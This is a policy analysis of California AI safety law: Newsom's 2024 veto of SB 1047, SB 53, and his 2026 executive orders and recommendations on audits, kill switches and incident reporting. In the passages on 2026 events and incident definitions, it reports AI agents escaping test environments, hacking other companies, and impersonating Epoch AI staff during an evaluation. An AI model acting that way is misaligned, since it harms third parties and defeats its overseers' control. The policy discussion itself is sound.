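Newsom wrote in his veto message that "Adaptability is critical," but he didn't mention that a state agency would have updated SB 1047's compute thresholds every year. The agency was to consider new research when making these updates, according to the copy of the bill in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). But it could not change the $100 million test, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech also pointed out.

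The $100 million cost requirement made the agency's power to update the compute threshold much weaker than it looks. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, the law would have covered almost no additional models, because training a model of that size costs about $10 million at the prices Pistillo and Villalobos give. The law would also have covered less as computing got cheaper, since a model trained with 10^26 operations would be exempt once its cost fell below $100 million. The agency could easily have exempted more models, but it had hardly any way to add them. This would have been a better objection for Newsom to make than his general remark about adaptability.

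A May 2024 draft of the bill, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, had dealt with this problem. It also covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. As methods improved, that test would have covered models trained with less and less compute. The final bill replaced it with fixed thresholds for compute and cost, which are easier for developers to plan around but go out of date. Casper and colleagues recommend a simpler fix, which is to cover any model that meets either the cost threshold or the compute threshold.

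The group Newsom convened took a view of thresholds between his and the bill's. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any legislation and called thresholds imperfect but necessary. They advised against using training compute alone and thought it might work best as a first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. They also wanted the state to be able to replace the measure itself when it stops working, which SB 1047 did not allow. The EU's law is closer to their advice, since officials can consider other signs, such as test results and numbers of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a model below the threshold.

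A first filter would help with only one of Newsom's complaints. Officials could excuse the model that answers questions about parcels after a closer look, but they would never look at the biology model, because the filter would already have let it through. To catch the biology model, the state would need a threshold based on what models can do. Bommasani and colleagues find this approach promising but doubt that today's tests are trustworthy enough. A developer whose model is small and cheap may also never run those tests.

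SB 1047 had one provision for such cases. AGORA's copy of the bill shows that the whistleblower protections extended to employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, "including a model that is not a covered model". But they applied only to employees of companies that also had a covered model, so they would not have protected anyone at the invented biology company.

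### Which models caused trouble in 2026

Events in 2026 offer some support to both sides. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models. Many such models would fall below a threshold like SB 1047's, and their developers can't withdraw them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that officials learn little from rules based on training scale about how people adapt and share models like these.

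On the other side, the largest developers' own models left their test environments in incidents over the summer. Rules for large developers are a natural response to that kind of failure, and SB 1047 had some, such as the shutdown requirement and the duty to report dangerous autonomous behavior. But these would have applied only to models above the threshold, and GPT-5 shows that a leading developer's model might fall below it.

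In three episodes in October, AI agents undergoing an outside safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, according to an incident report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The agents did not access any private data.

Newsom was right that a size threshold would miss dangerous models, and he said so before most of the evidence existed, but he was less accurate about which models it would miss. The clearest misses are general models that developers learned to train with less compute, and a lower threshold without the $100 million test would have caught several of them. The small, specialized models he warned about are a better reason to reject size as the measure altogether, but there is weaker evidence that they are as dangerous as the largest models.

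### Whether the public would have relaxed

Newsom's second claim is true only if people know about the law, think it protects them from more than it does, and then worry less or ask for less. He gave no evidence for this, and because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody can observe how it would have changed public opinion.

In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48 percent said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent said they were optimistic or excited. That leaves room for a law to reassure people, falsely or otherwise, but the survey doesn't show whether one would. A fairer test would be to ask people what they think a law covers, before and after it passes. Researchers could try this with SB 53, which is also limited by size and has been in force since January 2026.

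Until someone shows otherwise, there are reasons to doubt that SB 1047 would have given the public much of a false sense of security. Almost every safety law leaves something out, and legislators could pass very few if that were enough reason to reject one. SB 1047 would also have made companies publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and reading about how a model might help cause mass casualties probably wouldn't reassure people.

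The worry is more convincing when applied to compliance. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and very few complied. SB 1047 likewise let developers make their own reasonable estimate of whether a model had cost more than $100 million. If they had counted costs as narrowly as in DeepSeek's $6 million figure, the law could have looked strict but covered few models, and Californians would have had little way of knowing.

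## Whether safety rules curtail innovation, and what Newsom did later

Opponents expected SB 1047 to slow AI research by exposing developers to lawsuits, making them responsible for modified copies of open models, adding compliance costs and driving companies out of California. The bill at least partly addressed each of these concerns.

### How SB 1047 might have slowed innovation

Developers feared being held liable for harm that others caused with their models. The final bill limited that risk. Only the attorney general could sue over its safety duties, and a developer had to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance", which is closer to a guarantee. Still, no court had decided what counts as reasonable care against an AI-assisted bioweapon, and a cautious company might have held back a useful model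 until one did.

Developers could still be sued after the veto. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents, according to a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

The duties for modified copies were a bigger problem. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy unless another company fine-tuned it with so much compute that the job would have cost about $30 million. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests costs far less. The bill required only reasonable care from the original developer and did not make it shut down copies outside its control, but it was unclear what reasonable care meant for a file that anyone could download and change.

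Compliance would have cost money too, but mostly for companies that could afford to train a covered model or spend heavily on fine-tuning one. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to pay for identity checks on some customers. If a developer's protocol, tests and audit had cost $2 million in total, they would have added at most 2 percent to the cost of training a covered model from scratch, and about 7 percent to the cost of a $30 million fine-tuning run. Delay might have mattered more, since a company that spends an extra month testing can lose its lead to a rival. The bill also offered smaller researchers some help through CalCompute, a public computing cluster, although that part depended on future funding.

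Wiener answered concerns that companies would leave California by saying that SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business there, wherever it was based. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have had to comply unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Some engineers might still have preferred a state with friendlier politicians.

### SB 53, the law Newsom signed

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026. An Assembly committee had passed an earlier version 10 to 0, according to a California Assembly analysis (2025).

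SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risk and lets them decide what to do. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law.

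| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, with no cost test |
| Company threshold | None | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
| Serious harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
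| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also left out the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the identity checks at large computing clusters, the Board of Frontier Models, and the duties covering copies modified by other people. It kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute.

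For a model with $1 billion of training compute, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But SB 1047's largest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, while a company can owe a penalty under SB 53 just for failing to publish its framework or for ignoring it.

SB 53 fixed one flaw in SB 1047's threshold by adding a developer's fine-tuning to the compute used for the original model, so a company can no longer escape the law by starting from a model just below the limit. But the law still does not cover a small biology model, however dangerous, and if Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5 also falls below the threshold. The revenue test narrows the law further. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security therefore applies at least as well to the law he signed as to the bill he vetoed.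 He could reply that a partial law is worth having when it costs companies little, which fits the reading of his veto as a judgment that SB 1047 offered too little benefit for its cost.

SB 53 defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did, and the difference soon mattered. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count separately if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent leaves its test environment and hacks another company, the incident might not be reportable under SB 53, though it could have been under SB 1047.

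In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a response to an evidence dilemma. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for later rules, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

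Some Californians wanted more regulation almost immediately. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

### The procurement order of March 2026

Newsom's next step went beyond transparency but concerned the state's own purchases of AI. On 30 March 2026 he issued Executive Order N-5-26, which told two state departments to develop certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Companies would have to attest to their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and civil rights.

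The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, called this "the exact framework he decried in 2024". It argued that the order leaves key terms undefined, gives rejected companies no way to appeal, and holds a tool that summarizes meeting notes to the same standards as one that tries to predict crime. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 because it applied stringent standards to basic functions regardless of risk, so the comparison is fair on that point.

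But a company that dislikes the state's purchasing terms can sell to someone else, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to a covered model even if the state never bought it. The departments could also set different terms for different uses when they write the certifications. R Street also complains that Newsom bypassed the public hearings SB 1047 went through. That is a reasonable criticism of the order, but it doesn't show a contradiction, because he never objected to the process in his veto message.

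### The return of the kill switch

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a way for the state to certify independent verification organizations, outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom also signed measures on children's use of chatbots and on data centers. In *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), his office announced new protections for workers.

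By then the public mood had changed. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, called Newsom's next step a "change of tune".

On 18 September he issued *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider:

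- placing independent verification organizations inside the labs of all large frontier developers for periodic audits;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

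All of these except auditors inside the labs had some counterpart in SB 1047. The order also set distant deadlines for the two new laws. The agency has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations and until December 2027 to prepare for the auditor registry.

In the order, Newsom reviews his AI policies since 2023 but doesn't mention SB 1047 or say whether he still thinks the veto was right. He justifies acting now by citing apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He could defend the veto by saying that in 2024 he asked for rules based on evidence, and that the evidence has now arrived. But SB 1047 was meant to put precautions in place before such incidents happened, and Newsom had agreed in his veto message that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

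Politics may also have played a part. Reporters widely expect Newsom to run for president, and he has presented his proposals as a contrast with President Donald Trump, who dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

### The recommendations of November 2026

The agency published its 85-page report on 18 November. Newsom's office summarized it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency proposed that the state set minimum safety standards itself and that companies undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

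According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state's shutdown power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to seek a court order. Companies would also have 48 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047 and 15 days under SB 53.

Another recommendation, which has no counterpart in SB 1047, would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

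It is less clear how many companies the new rules would cover. Newsom's office promised "Baseline standards for all AI developers", which would address his earlier complaint about small models. But the details released so far suggest that size would still matter. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, welcomed the idea that a company spending heavily on AI research should count as a "large frontier developer" whatever its revenue (comment reprinted by the governor's office in *What they are saying*, 2026). That would cover a well-funded startup with no product yet, but not a small biology company. The recommended shutdown duty is also for developers of large systems. The biggest companies would probably still have the heaviest duties, with some minimum standards for others.

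The independence of auditors is also unsettled. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The agency suggested that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors.

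Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, responded that the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. Before taking that job, he had helped lead the expert group Newsom convened in 2024.

### Newsom's last weeks and his successor

On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week to let agencies start preparing for AI safety laws that the legislature had not yet passed, according to a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He said four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills based on the November recommendations. McNerney has proposed safety standards with mandatory evaluations, and another state senator, Josh Becker, has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development.

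Newsom wanted the legislature to pass the bills in a special session so that they could take effect immediately. But a new legislature is due to be sworn in on 7 December, so the decision to call a special session will more likely fall to Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect. When a reporter asked Newsom whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he replied that he was doing his job and that there was "no time to waste".

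Becerra seems to want much the same laws. In a statement the Governor of California published in November, he called the recommendations a starting point and said that California has the country's first frontier AI safety law but "does not yet have the strongest". He promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", and said he would adjust the rules further where the evidence justified it.

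### What has happened to innovation since

In Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom wrote that California's AI laws prove that innovation and economic growth are "fully compatible" with appropriate guardrails. His main evidence is that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California.

Newsom had used the same figure, 32 of 50, in the veto message two years earlier, before SB 53 existed, and he repeated it in June 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). Lists of leading AI companies change a lot in two years. A new count could have come to 32 again, but Newsom's staff more likely reused the old number. He gave no source for it in the order.

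Even a new count would be a poor measure. It would fall if a company moved its headquarters, but not if a company decided against publishing a model or someone decided against founding a startup. It could also fall for harmless reasons, such as a company going public. Anthropic, one of the state's most valuable AI companies, did so in November 2026 and no longer belongs on a list of private companies.

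That share sale is better evidence than the count. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, put Anthropic's valuation at $1.3 trillion. Investors bought shares at that valuation when the San Francisco company was already subject to SB 53, and they could read about the November recommendations before the sale. Ziosi and colleagues also report striking advances in AI for mathematics and coding during the year after SB 53 passed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a state safety law would quickly cripple the industry.

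Experience with SB 53 is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 lacks most of what opponents disliked about the earlier bill. Meta can publish a model today without having to guard against what others might do with modified versions, and no company has to pay for a yearly audit or withhold a model that fails a legal test of risk. Large developers were already publishing safety policies before SB 53 required them to, so the law may have changed their behavior only slightly. A stricter law might still do a lot of damage, even if SB 53 does little.

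SB 53 has also been in force for less than a year. Companies planned and financed many of the models they released in 2026 before it took effect, and any effect on where people start companies would take years to appear. Meanwhile, the AI boom could hide a loss. If investment would have grown by 50 percent without a law, and the law reduced the total by 5 percent, investment would still grow by 42.5 percent. The governor could then truthfully announce a record year despite the loss.

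Comparing California with other states would help, but New York and Illinois now have similar frameworks, and California's lead in AI makes it unlike anywhere else. Researchers could look for narrower effects, such as Californian companies publishing fewer open models than their foreign rivals, or new AI companies registering elsewhere more often. Newsom's order gave no figures for these effects, or for investment or relocation.

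The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would be a different kind of test, because its purpose is to slow one line of research. Newsom can reasonably argue that this research is too dangerous to leave unlimited, but he could not also call the cap "fully compatible" with innovation, at least not with the innovation it is meant to stop. In 2024 he counted the possible loss of innovation against SB 1047, and two years later his administration asked for the power to limit some innovation deliberately.
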